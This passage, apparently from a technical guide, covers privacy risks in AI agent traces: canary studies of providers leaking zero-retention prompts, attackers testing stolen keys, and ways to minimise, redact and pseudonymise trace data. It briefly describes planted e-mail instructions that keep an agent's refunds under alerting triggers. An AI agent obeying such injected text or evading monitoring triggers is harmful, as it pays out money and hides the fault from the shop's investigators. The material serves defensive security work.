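The study also found that an AI lab in China, which sold its own models and which Moore did not name, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. The software that opened these links also opened links from prompts that the researchers had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so those prompts, or at least the links in them, had reached the lab.

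An automatic security check could explain a visit to a link, but it doesn't explain some of the other activity as easily. A program on another cloud service tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to the lab's models. The problem also extended beyond China. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after the researchers had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service.

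The best evidence that a prompt had been stored came 24 days after the researchers sent it, when somebody posted its secret link on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a saved copy of the prompt.

These findings show three ways zero data retention can fail. An attacker can copy a request before the provider can delete it, the provider can pass the request to another company that keeps its own records, or the provider can ignore the setting. All three happened in the study, but its bait cannot show how often they happen to ordinary customers. Moore's team chose which services to test, and the published results do not include a leak rate for each.

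### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

OpenRouter, a large router, had sent some of the affected traffic to these companies. On 22 November, three days after Moore published his study, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. It included some of the 125 only as a precaution. The tests had found no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December OpenRouter had still not named the three providers, according to anoni.net, although it had notified all customers who might have been affected.

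Customers rely on the zero-data-retention status to decide where their prompts go. They can tell OpenRouter to use only endpoints that have it, but OpenRouter cannot see what happens inside a provider's systems. Providers that lost the status must pass a review to get it back. OpenRouter is also adapting Moore's method to keep testing providers, and is checking whether they forward requests to anyone else. Repeated tests should catch a provider that forwards or scrapes prompts, but would be less likely to catch one that stores them and never touches the bait.

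Novita, one of the providers that published a notice, confirmed it had forwarded some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, to MiniMax's own service. On 24 November MiniMax published its own notice in response to OpenRouter's findings. As anoni.net reports, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically visited some of them. The requests included some that OpenRouter had listed as zero-retention. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

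MiniMax's explanation is plausible, since security software often checks links for malicious pages. But a private link can work like a password. Anyone with the link to a shared document may be able to open it, and a password-reset link may work only once. To protect its systems, MiniMax had also created a new log from requests that customers had asked providers not to keep. It has deleted the links from the log and switched off this monitoring on the forwarding routes it identified.

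Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, gave its customers more cautious advice. It told people who had used three of the models to assume that any confidential information they had sent had been exposed. It also advised them to search their prompts and the models' replies for keys, passwords and private links, and to cancel any they found.

### Searching the haul for working keys

Thieves who steal prompts tend to look for credentials first. The person who downloaded Together's samples searched them for keys to other services and tested the ones they found. Five were canaries from the Dragos study. When Together published its notice, it was still checking whether the thief had also found real keys.

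In the largest Dragos breach, the attacker tried some of the AWS keys within hours. The attacker listed the files stored in the accounts and searched two Amazon services where companies keep other passwords and settings. The attacker then tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and to add new users, which would have let the attacker back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key. In all, the planted keys led to tens of thousands of requests to AWS. On 1 November, the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, to check which keys still worked.

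*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that stole 53 canary AWS keys from decoy web servers over six days. The machines tried each key within ten seconds, on the cheapest model that Bedrock offered. None of these keys came from traces, but a thief could run the same kind of program on a stolen trace store.

At that speed, a company cannot count on noticing a theft and cancelling its keys in time. Keys that expire automatically help more, though mainly against the theft of stored traces. If the access token in record 3 lasts fifteen minutes, a thief who copies last week's traces cannot use it, but someone who intercepts the live lookup can use it until it expires. A short lifetime also does not protect Ines Vogel's address or the fact that she has eczema, because both are still true after the token expires.

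### Planting canaries in a trace store

Moore advises developers to put canary credentials in what they send to AI services and to treat any use of one as a security incident. The shop can do the same with its stored traces. It could invent a customer, have the agent process a refund for her, and then add a working key for an empty account to the stored trace. If it puts a different key in each copy (one in the trace store, one at the monitoring service and one in the developers' tests), it can tell which copy leaked by which key is used. Because these keys were never part of a live request, their use would point to the theft of a stored trace rather than interception.

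The shop has to add the canary keys after any filter that removes credentials from traces has run, or the filter will remove them too. It should also keep them out of real customers' traces, where an investigator might mistake one for a genuine leak. A canary alerts the shop only after the theft, and a thief who wants only customers' addresses and medical details may never trigger one.

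## Choosing what to record

The most reliable way to protect data is to leave it out of the trace, because a thief who copies the trace store gets only what the company recorded. The company also doesn't have to encrypt, guard or delete data it never recorded, but an investigator cannot recover that data either.

European law requires some of this restraint for personal data. Under Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a company can also hold too little. A purpose as broad as debugging could justify recording almost anything, so the shop should write down narrower ones, such as finding out why a refund went to the wrong person.

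In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber applies the principle to the data an agent may use. She wants companies to assess every field before they deploy the agent, and asks, for example, whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files or only a supplier's risk score. Traces need a separate assessment, because an agent may need data that is unnecessary for checking its work. The refund agent needs the access token to query the order database, but no investigator needs to read the token.

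### Sorting fields by harm and use

For each field in the refund trace, the shop can ask what a thief could do with it and which question it would help an investigator answer. Lasting harm, such as the exposure of Ines Vogel's eczema, should count for more than the theft of a token that the shop can cancel. A field's usefulness depends on the question. For example, a status code can show that a payment went through, but not why.

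If a field is dangerous and no investigator needs it, the software should never record it. If investigators need only the field's length or timing, the software can record that metadata alone. If another system already holds the content, the span can contain a *reference* to it, such as the number of an e-mail. The software can also record some content in full for a random sample of tasks, or only when a *trigger* fires, such as an unusually large refund. The shop should always record the few fields that are very useful and do little harm.

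| Field | Harm if stolen | What it helps an investigator find out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token (record 3) | Opens the order database until it expires | Nothing that its name and permissions would not show | Never record the token; record its name and permissions |
| Customer's message (record 1) | Identifies her and reveals her eczema | What she asked for, and whether the message contained planted instructions | Reference to the e-mail in the shop's mailbox |
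| Shop's instructions (records 2, 4, 6) | Reveals refund rules but no customer data | Which rules the model had | Reference to a numbered version |
| Conversation repeated in each model call (records 2, 4, 6) | The same as all its parts | Which messages the model had received | Metadata only: length and a list of the messages |
| Customer record (record 3) | Reveals her address, telephone number and past orders | Whose record the lookup returned | Reference: customer number and version of the record |
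| Order numbers and refund amount (records 2 to 5) | Little, without access to the order database | Which order the agent looked up and refunded | Always record |
| Model's reasoning (records 2, 4) | May repeat anything the model has read | Why the model approved the refund | In full when a trigger fires, and in 1% of other tasks |
| Reply (record 6) | Identifies her and may mention her eczema | What the shop told her | Reference to the sent e-mail |
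| Times, names of models and tools, status codes | Little | Whether and when each step ran | Always record |

These choices would leave enough evidence to narrow down the cause if the money went to the wrong Vogel. If the model's request contained order number 48213 but the software looked up 4821, the scaffolding cut the number short. If the software looked up the right number but got back a single, wrong customer, the fault is in the database. If it got back two customers and the refund request contains the wrong customer's order number, the model picked the wrong person. An investigator can distinguish these causes using a few numbers, without seeing a name or an address. Anyone with access to the order database can still connect the numbers to people, which is one reason to replace the numbers with pseudonyms.

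The content a reference points to can change. If the other Vogel moves house, the customer database will show her new address, so the span has to record which version of her record the agent read, and the shop has to keep that version. The reference should also be a plain identifier, because a link that opens the content without a login would expose it to anyone who steals the trace.

Sampling works for faults that recur. If the shop records a share *p* of its tasks in full, chosen at random, and a fault affects *k* tasks, the chance of having at least one complete example is

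1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A 1% sample has a 63% chance of including a fault that affects 100 refunds, and a 95% chance of including one that affects 300. If Ines Vogel disputes her refund, there is only a 1% chance that the shop has her complete trace. The software should sample whole tasks, because sampling single spans would leave gaps in every trace.

### Content in the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give a standard name to each field, or *attribute*, of a span, and put content and metadata in separate attributes. The developer's instructions go in `gen_ai.system_instructions`, the conversation sent to the model in `gen_ai.input.messages` and the model's response in `gen_ai.output.messages`. A tool call's parameters go in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and its result in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. All five attributes are opt-in, so software that follows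 the conventions should leave them empty until a developer turns them on.

OpenTelemetry still marks the conventions as in development and has moved them to their own repository, according to its notice *Moved*. Content capture was still opt-in when TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, described the conventions in August 2026.

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* show the difference with a question about the weather in Paris. With content capture off, the trace shows that the model received 47 tokens, wrote 17 and stopped to call a tool. It then shows that the software ran a tool called get_weather, and that a second model call received 97 tokens and wrote 52. A reader can follow the sequence and estimate its cost, but cannot tell which city the user asked about or what the tool returned. In the refund example, the same settings would hide the order numbers as well as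 the mention of eczema.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. By default, software leaves it out. Software can also write it into the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable if the volume is manageable and the trace store complies with any applicable privacy rules, for example while developers are still testing an agent. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in external storage and putting only a reference in the span. The company can then give engineers access to the spans but not to the conversations.

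To do this, the developer supplies a *hook*, a piece of code that the recording software runs at each model call. The hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs, uploads them and adds the reference to the span. OpenTelemetry's Python package for recording calls to OpenAI's models, *OpenAI Instrumentation*, includes a ready-made hook that can save the text to a local folder or to cloud storage. The package keeps the text out of the span unless the developer has also turned on ordinary content capture, which puts a second copy there.

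Sampling traces can also leave more text in storage than expected, because OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend running the hook whether or not the software keeps the span. A company that keeps 1% of its traces but uploads content through a simple hook would still store the text of every conversation. The hook also receives the whole conversation at every call, so it should store each message only once.

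### What toolkits record by default

Monitoring services and agent toolkits differ in whether they record content by default, and Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes both defaults within one service. Grafana's libraries for building agents capture system prompts and messages unaltered, and Grafana suggests filtering sensitive data before export. Its ready-made integrations for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor send only metadata, including the model, token counts, tool names and timing. The conversations stay on the developer's computer unless the developer changes the mode.

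Sentry, another monitoring company, now records more by default. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, its agent integrations collect prompts, responses, tool parameters and tool results unless the developer turns this off. Before version 3.0 of its library, Sentry treated this content as personal data and normally left it out. A company that upgrades without checking the setting could start sending its customers' messages to Sentry.

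OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also records a great deal. OpenAI's *Tracing* explains that tracing is on by default and covers model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents. The toolkit's code on GitHub shows that in 2025 traces also included potentially sensitive data by default, such as the inputs and outputs of tool calls. OpenAI does not offer this tracing to organisations with a zero-data-retention policy.

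Coding agents tend to export less by default. The Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, the example used in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, leaves out prompts and tool parameters unless the developer turns them on. Anthropic leaves tracing off in Claude Code. LangWatch, which sells a monitoring service, lists four switches for recording Claude Code's content: users' prompts, the input to each tool call, its output, and the complete request and response of every model call. The last switch captures most of what the other three cover, so a developer who turns it on protects little by leaving the others off.

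Each of these switches controls a whole category of content, such as tool results. A developer who switches on tool results to see which customer the lookup returned also records that customer's address and telephone number. To follow the table for the refund, the shop has to write its own code to select individual fields. It could do this in an OpenTelemetry hook, which can change messages before the software records them.

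### The four FINOS levels

A company with many agents may prefer to choose a general level of detail for each one before deciding which individual fields to record. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, defines four levels, numbered 0 to 3, in its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*.

| Level | What the company records | Recommended uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Zero data retention | Basic security events, such as failed logins, and a written explanation of why it keeps so little | Low-stakes tasks with human oversight, software development with code review, cases where a leak would do more harm than an audit would do good |
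| 1: Basic flow reconstruction | Prompts and data flows, data sources, times, tool calls and final decisions, without detailed reasoning | Moderate-stakes tasks, development and testing, systems with other oversight |
| 2: Explicit reasoning | All of level 1, and reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call | Live systems with significant business impact, regulated activities that require an explanation, decisions that affect customers |
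| 3: Comprehensive audit trail | All of levels 1 and 2, and full context about the customer, the business and the risks, with tamper-evident logging | High-risk financial transactions, regulatory compliance, fully autonomous or safety-critical systems |

At level 0, human review replaces a detailed record. This suits a coding agent when a programmer reads every change it makes, since the code shows most of what the agent did. It would not suit the refund agent, which pays out money before anyone has reviewed the refund.

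FINOS would probably put the refund agent at level 2, because its decisions affect customers. The shop would then record reasoning for every refund, which is more than the table above allows. But FINOS wrote its guidance for banks and insurers, whose decisions usually have greater consequences than a shop's refunds. It also lets a company use different levels for different tasks, so the shop could choose level 1 for small refunds and level 2 for large ones, as long as it writes down why.

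At the higher levels, a thief could also steal more data. Level 2 requires the agent to write explanations that it might not otherwise have produced, and models tend to restate private details when they reason. Even this record may be incomplete, because some providers hide part of their models' reasoning. FINOS says that companies using such models cannot fully reach level 3. But it considers levels 0 and 1 insufficient for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, because Article 12 of the Act requires those systems to log events automatically. A shop's refund agent is unlikely to be in that class.

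### What investigators lose

Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is to diagnose failures when a trace contains less. The failed runs in their collection, TraceElephant, come from three agent systems that answer research questions or repair software. Experts marked the step that made each failure inevitable and the agent, or part of an agent, responsible for it. One diagnostic tool, itself an AI agent, found the right step in 30% of cases with complete traces but only 17% with outputs alone. It named the right agent in 66% of cases with complete traces and 54% with outputs alone. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 76%, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%.

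The loss was smaller, from 30% to 23%, when the researchers hid only the task, the agents' standing instructions and their configuration. The instructions and configuration are usually the same for every customer and need not contain personal data. A company can store them once and refer to them by version. Leaving them out would do little for privacy and would make the logs less useful.

Even with complete traces, the tool was wrong about the step in seven out of ten cases. When the researchers also let a tool rerun the failed agent from a suspect step, accuracy rose only to 33%. The tools used models that are now old, but the task is hard for people too. When the experts first judged the decisive step independently, they agreed only moderately well, and they settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

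*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which kinds of content matter, using a fault much like the misdirected refund. In its simulated workflows, an agent has to update a particular ticket, document or order, but one component passes on a reference to a different, valid record. Later steps use that reference without raising an error, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, examined 312 traces, 216 of them faulty, and had to decide whether something had gone wrong and at which step it began.

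With complete traces, the models detected almost every failure and found the step where it began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then gave the models a reduced version, which the researchers call metadata, although it kept the tool parameters. The models still detected almost every failure but found the step where it began in at most 0.5% of cases. In 98% of their answers, they picked the step that changed the wrong record, where the damage first showed. A version limited to fields with a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry's general conventions gave equally poor results.

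In a further test on 144 of the faulty traces, Zhu and Pu hid one kind of information at a time or showed the models only a few kinds.

| What the models could see | Origin found, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Everything except which record each step had chosen | 0% |
| Everything except the list showing what each reference stood for | 9–66% |
| Everything except tool inputs, tool results and changes of state | 81–100% |
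| Only the steps' identities, their choices, the list of references and the final check | 86–100% |
| Only tool data, the final check and status codes | 0% |

Much of the bulky and sensitive content was unnecessary for tracing this kind of fault. Hiding the tool inputs and results did no harm for four of the five models. The weakest model found the origin in 40% of cases when it saw everything, but in at least 86% with the short selection, perhaps because the extra detail had led it to focus on later steps. The models did need the reference that each step had chosen, which Zhu and Pu call decision content. In the refund, this would be an order or customer number, which the shop can record without the model's full explanation.

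The zeros are less dramatic than they look because Zhu and Pu built the faulty traces in pairs that become identical once the chosen references are hidden. No method could do better than guess which of two steps was to blame. Real failures are more varied, and some will depend on the wording of a message. When the same five models examined 218 of the real failures from TraceElephant, they found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with content and in none without it.

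An incomplete trace can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong step. Zhu and Pu gave five models pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, and told them to answer only if the evidence pointed to one step. When the traces contained very little, no model blamed a step. When the traces contained a lot but lacked the deciding information, Claude Opus 5 blamed one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Asking the models to first rule out other explanations lowered the rate for three of them, but not for DeepSeek or Qwen. If the shop uses a model to read its traces, it should mark every field it has left out and tell the model what is missing.

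### Raising capture on a trigger

Ezell and colleagues make the strongest argument for recording everything, which is that nobody knows beforehand what an investigation will need. A company can partly address this problem by recording little about ordinary tasks and everything about suspicious ones.

The software should hold the complete trace in temporary memory, a *buffer*, until the task ends. The cause of a problem tends to come several steps before the visible damage, so software that starts recording in full only after a trigger fires will usually miss it. If a trigger has fired by the end of the task, the software saves the whole trace. Otherwise, it saves the fields it always records and discards the rest. A crash can erase the buffer, and an intruder on the server could read it, but the intruder would find minutes of conversations rather than the months that a trace store may hold.

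With a buffer, the shop doesn't have to predict which fields it will need, but it must recognise a suspicious task before it discards the trace. This is easy for a large refund or a tool that returns an error. The refund to the wrong Vogel causes no error, so the shop will miss it unless somebody has added a trigger for lookups that return more than one customer. If Ines Vogel complains two weeks later that her money never came, the shop will already have discarded the reasoning. It can record the next such refunds in full, which helps if the fault recurs.

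Attackers make the problem worse because they can learn to avoid triggers. Someone who plants instructions in an e-mail can keep each refund below the limit, and every step will report success. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, lists logging only errors as a mistake, because a company needs the successful steps to reconstruct what happened. It also warns against recording personal data or credentials in reasoning traces. A company can do both by recording every step but leaving out the sensitive text.

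Triggers therefore work best as an addition to a small permanent record. For the refund agent, that record would contain the order and customer numbers, the amounts and the references. The shop would also record the agent's reasoning for large refunds, odd lookups and the 1% sample. The reference to Ines Vogel's e-mail would let an investigator look for planted instructions for as long as the shop keeps the e-mail. But an attacker can change or remove a web page after an agent has read it, so a company whose agent reads web pages should save their text every time, preferably in a restricted store.

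## Removing or replacing identifiers

Even if the shop chooses its fields carefully, some of the text it keeps will name people. The model's reasoning may mention Ines Vogel, and her order number can identify her even without her name. The shop can delete or mask such values, or replace them with tokens that an investigator can still compare. Comparing tokens is enough to diagnose many faults. For example, to find out why a refund went to the wrong customer named Vogel, an investigator has to see that two records belong to different people, but doesn't need to know who they are.

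### Pattern matching

A simple filter looks for values with a fixed format. Developers describe the format with a *regular expression*, a short formula for a sequence of characters. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026), the manual for one such filter, gives a formula for Visa card numbers that matches a 4 followed by 12 or 15 more digits. The filter replaces each match with asterisks. It runs quickly, and developers can predict what it will catch.

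Pattern matching misses any format that nobody anticipated. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source program, which uses patterns to find structured values. Presidio found every US Social Security number, even in messy text. It missed e-mail addresses spelled out in the style of "john at gmail dot com", telephone numbers with extensions, and card numbers with unusual spacing.

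Patterns also match text they shouldn't. Presidio labelled plain numbers such as 6574 and 79327 as dates, and about half of the dates of birth it reported in messy text were wrong. A filter with that fault could delete an order number that an investigator would need, such as 48213 in the refund trace.

### Trained detectors

Names and places have no fixed format, so software needs a model trained on labelled examples to recognise them. Presidio combines such a model, by default one from the spaCy language toolkit, with patterns, rules and checksums (calculations that check whether a string of digits can be a real card number). A developer can also ask a general language model to list the personal data in a text.

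Zafar and Nowaczyk compared spaCy alone, Presidio and the small language model Qwen2.5-3B on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table gives *recall*, the share of identifiers that a detector found. spaCy alone scored the same as Presidio on names and locations.

| Identifier | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
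|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Location | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| E-mail address | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Telephone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Qwen had the best overall score but still missed 21% of the identifiers in messy text. That figure is only a rough guide to how much a redaction filter would miss. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a miss if Qwen labelled a card number as a Social Security number, although a filter that masks both would have removed it. But they also accepted any match that overlapped the identifier, so a detector could score well and still leave half an address in place. All the examples were synthetic and most were in English, and larger models would probably do better.

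Detectors can miss identifiers in real documents, even identifiers with a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents from *RVL-CDIP*, a public collection of 400,000 document images. Presidio found the Social Security number in 97% of the documents that had one, Google's detector in 93%, Amazon's in 77% and Microsoft's Azure service in 70%. The auditors were looking for eleven types of sensitive data, seven of which none of the tools detected. They eventually annotated the documents by hand.

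Newer detectors find more but also raise many false alarms. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, evaluated OpenAI's detector for personal data. On English customer-support text, it found 84% of the personal data, but only 46% of the passages it marked matched a labelled item exactly. On a combined measure of both kinds of error, where 0 is worst and 1 is best, it scored 0.60, against 0.43 for Presidio. It scored 0.98 on e-mail addresses but only 0.39 on names and 0.30 on postal addresses. In a test on general text, it found hardly any names in Arabic or Cyrillic script.

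A company can improve on this by training a detector on its own messages. Uppala trained an older open model on 100 labelled customer-support examples in German, and it scored 0.83, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's detector without such training. The training and test examples came from the same synthetic dataset, which probably inflated the trained model's score.

Small error rates add up over a long trace. If a detector finds each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* with probability *r*^*n*. At 95% recall, it has only a 36% chance of finding every identifier in a trace that contains 20. Even one partial match can leave enough to identify someone. For example, if the detector recognises only a first name, Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* replaces it and leaves the surname. Microsoft warns that *Presidio* is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information,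 and recommends further protection.

Even a perfect detector of names would leave Ines Vogel's eczema in the trace.

### Removing whole fields

An organization can delete a field without examining its contents if the field holds nothing an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's redaction filter first deletes every field that is not on a list of permitted fields, then searches the remaining ones for forbidden patterns. In one of its examples, a span contains a description, an e-mail address, a card number and an internal ID. Only the description and e-mail address are on the list, so the filter deletes the card number and the ID without looking at either value.

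A log filter that uses a list of permitted fields is safer than one that uses a list of forbidden fields. If a developer adds a field for customers' dates of birth, the filter deletes it until somebody permits it. The filter can also record the names of the fields it removes. OpenTelemetry recommends this for testing but warns that the names can leak information, since a deleted field called "diagnosis" shows that the customer had a diagnosis.

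Sometimes it is enough to log part of a value. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* suggests keeping only the year or month of a date, the domain of an e-mail address, or all but the last part of an internet address. From the domain alone, an investigator could still see that a fault affected customers of one e-mail provider.

Deleting fields works best on structured data such as the customer record. It helps little with the model's reasoning, which is all stored in a single field of free text. Deleting fields can also remove evidence. If the shop deletes the customer number from record 3, an investigator can no longer tell whose record the lookup returned.

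### Keyed pseudonyms

A redaction filter usually gives every name the same label, so if the lookup returns two customers called Vogel, both become "<PERSON>" and the investigator cannot tell them apart. A pseudonym is a token that replaces an identifier. Each customer always gets the same token, and no two customers share one.

Developers often make tokens with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can compute backwards. OpenTelemetry warns that people can still reverse hashes if there are few possible inputs. The shop's order numbers have five digits, so there are only 100,000 of them. A thief can hash every one in less than a second and look up each token in the list.

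A secret key prevents this. The usual method is HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a hash function:

token = HMAC(key, identifier)

A thief who lacks the key can't compute the list. OpenTelemetry's filter supports HMAC, and its documentation recommends it for values that are easy to guess, such as internet addresses. The version based on SHA-256 requires a key of at least 32 bytes. The shop has to store the key separately from the traces so that a thief can't take both at once.

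Presidio's hashing option solves the guessing problem differently. By default, it mixes a new random value into each hash, so two mentions of the same customer get different tokens. A developer who needs to match them has to change that setting.

The software also has to convert each identifier to a standard form before computing the token. Otherwise Ines.Vogel@example.com and ines.vogel@example.com would get different tokens, and one customer would look like two. If the shop wants a single token for her name, e-mail address and customer number, the software can look up her customer number and always compute the token from that.

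The table shows part of the refund trace after the model has picked the wrong Vogel. The tokens are shortened.

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Message | Ines Vogel asks for a refund on order 48213 because the wool set off her eczema. | customer_4e1 asks for a refund on order_a93 because the wool set off her [health detail]. |
| 3: Lookup result | Customer 7719, Ines Vogel, order 48213, wool blanket. Customer 8802, Jonas Vogel, order 50977, wool blanket. | customer_4e1, order_a93, wool blanket. customer_c07, order_d15, wool blanket. |
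| 4: Reasoning and request | "Vogel bought the blanket twelve days ago, within the thirty days." Refund order 50977. | "surname_b52 bought the blanket twelve days ago, within the thirty days." Refund order_d15. |
| 5: Refund | Order 50977, €79 | order_d15, €79 |

An investigator can see that customer_4e1 asked about order_a93 and that the money went to order_d15, which belongs to customer_c07. The surname in the reasoning has its own token because the software cannot determine which Vogel it refers to. The shop has masked the mention of eczema separately, because it is not an identifier and a pseudonym would not help.

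European law still treats most pseudonymised data as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonyms make data harder to link to a person but don't remove the link completely. The shop has the key, so its own traces remain personal data.

Whether the logs are personal data for an outside repair firm without the key is less settled. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB's July draft accepts that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The consultation on the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), ran until 30 October.

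### Comparison facts

The shop can also make the comparison itself and export only the result as a *comparison fact*, such as "the refunded order's owner is not the requested customer". In the refund example, this statement could replace both customer tokens. The recipient would then have no token to match against other traces.

The shop has to decide beforehand which comparisons an investigator will need, and its software has to make them correctly. If the shop uses pseudonyms instead, the investigator can compare any two tokens in the trace, including pairs nobody thought of when designing the export.

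### Where each method can run

LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, which documents the gateway's Presidio integration, lists several points at which the gateway can mask personal data, including before a model call, after it, before a tool call, and only in the logs. With the logs-only setting, the model provider still receives the unmasked data.

Companies can also redact in a *collector*, a program that gathers spans from their agents and forwards them to a trace store. Honeycomb's *handle sensitive information* recommends using a collector to remove data before it leaves the company's environment. The last chance to redact is when the company exports a stored trace to somebody else.

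| Where the software runs | Suitable methods | Who may already have the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent, before a model call | Patterns, detectors, pseudonyms | The agent's own software and the tools that supplied the data |
| In the agent, when it writes a span | All methods | Also the model provider |
| In the collector | Patterns, detectors, field removal, pseudonyms | Also the collector and anyone who can read its incoming traffic |
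| At export from the trace store | All methods | Also the trace store, its backups and everyone with access to them |

Redacting early limits exposure, but if the software replaces the order number before the lookup, it must restore the real number in the tool call or the lookup will fail. Models do not always return placeholders intact. A reviewer checking *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) found 43 placeholders in one answer that the model had rewritten in square brackets. The benchmark had neither counted nor scored them, and its result for the tool was near-perfect.

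Comparison facts are easiest to produce at export, when the software has the whole trace. A collector that handles one span at a time may never hold both the customer's request in record 1 and the lookup result in record 3 at the same time. The agent's own software has both and could record the fact as it runs, but only for comparisons its developers had already planned.

### Measuring repairs and identification together

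In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu and colleagues used the same traces to test how much these methods hinder an investigator and how well they hide a customer. They built three workflows with invented customers: one extracts a customer's records from a file and delivers them, one reconciles customers' totals, and one adds up transactions for a report. They then introduced seven families of fault: wrong settings for reading data, outdated references, incomplete searches, a wrong way of writing the output, changed values, the wrong customer's records, and records from several customers mixed together.

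The main test used 240 runs, 210 with a fault and 30 without. The researchers exported each run under 15 policies, which ranged from keeping the complete trace to keeping only metadata. A diagnostic program read each export and could propose a small change to the workflow's settings. The researchers applied any proposed change to a copy of the workflow, reran it and compared the output with the correct answer. This is stricter than asking only for a diagnosis, because a program can name the right fault and still propose a repair that doesn't work.

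In one case, the workflow should have returned 64 records for customer A but returned 16 that belonged to customer B. With the complete trace, the program detected the mismatch and corrected the setting that selects the owner. When pattern redaction replaced both identifiers with placeholders, the program could not determine whether they were equal, so it changed nothing and the output still contained B's records. Pseudonyms gave the two customers different tokens, and comparison facts recorded that no returned record belonged to the requested customer. Either method gave the program enough information to make the right repair without revealing A's identity.

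An attacking program then tried to identify the customer each run concerned. It had a list of 32 candidates and searched the export for each one's identifiers, including encoded and partial forms. It succeeded if the requested customer alone got the highest score. The researchers separately counted the exports that contained the requested customer's full identifier or e-mail address, regardless of the other candidates' scores.

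| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 | Customer's full identifier exposed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Sensitive fields removed | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, an open-source filter | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
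| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, new key for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The repair column includes 20 faults that left the output correct. Excluding those, the program repaired 120 of 190 wrong outputs after pattern redaction and all 190 with either comparison facts or pseudonyms.

Most of the lost repairs concerned ownership. The program detected all 60 wrong-customer and mixed-records faults in complete traces, but none after pattern redaction or field removal. With metadata alone, it still detected 115 of 120 structural faults, such as an incomplete search.

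The attack made only 65 identifications from complete traces, fewer than from redacted ones, because it counts a tie as a failure. A complete trace also contains the identifiers of two other customers whose records are in the same data, and they often tie with the requested customer for the highest score. Pattern redaction breaks the tie by removing many of these competing identifiers while leaving some of the requested customer's, for example in an encoded e-mail address. A real thief facing a tie would still have narrowed 32 candidates to three at most, and could probably read the request to see which one it named.

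Pattern redaction hid the full identifier in 77 runs, but fragments were usually enough for the attack to succeed. A simpler search identified only 49 customers in the same exports, compared with 225 when the program also tried parts of identifiers and variants such as addresses written with "at" and "dot". A company that checks its redaction by searching only for exact values is likely to overestimate how safe the redaction is.

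The zero results for pseudonyms and comparison facts should be interpreted with similar care. Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software to recognise the same forms of identifier that the attack searched for. A more literal version, which replaced identifiers from a list but handled encoded forms inconsistently, left customers identifiable in 161 of 240 runs. A real shop's messages also contain nicknames, misspellings and descriptions that no list covers.

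### A second repair program

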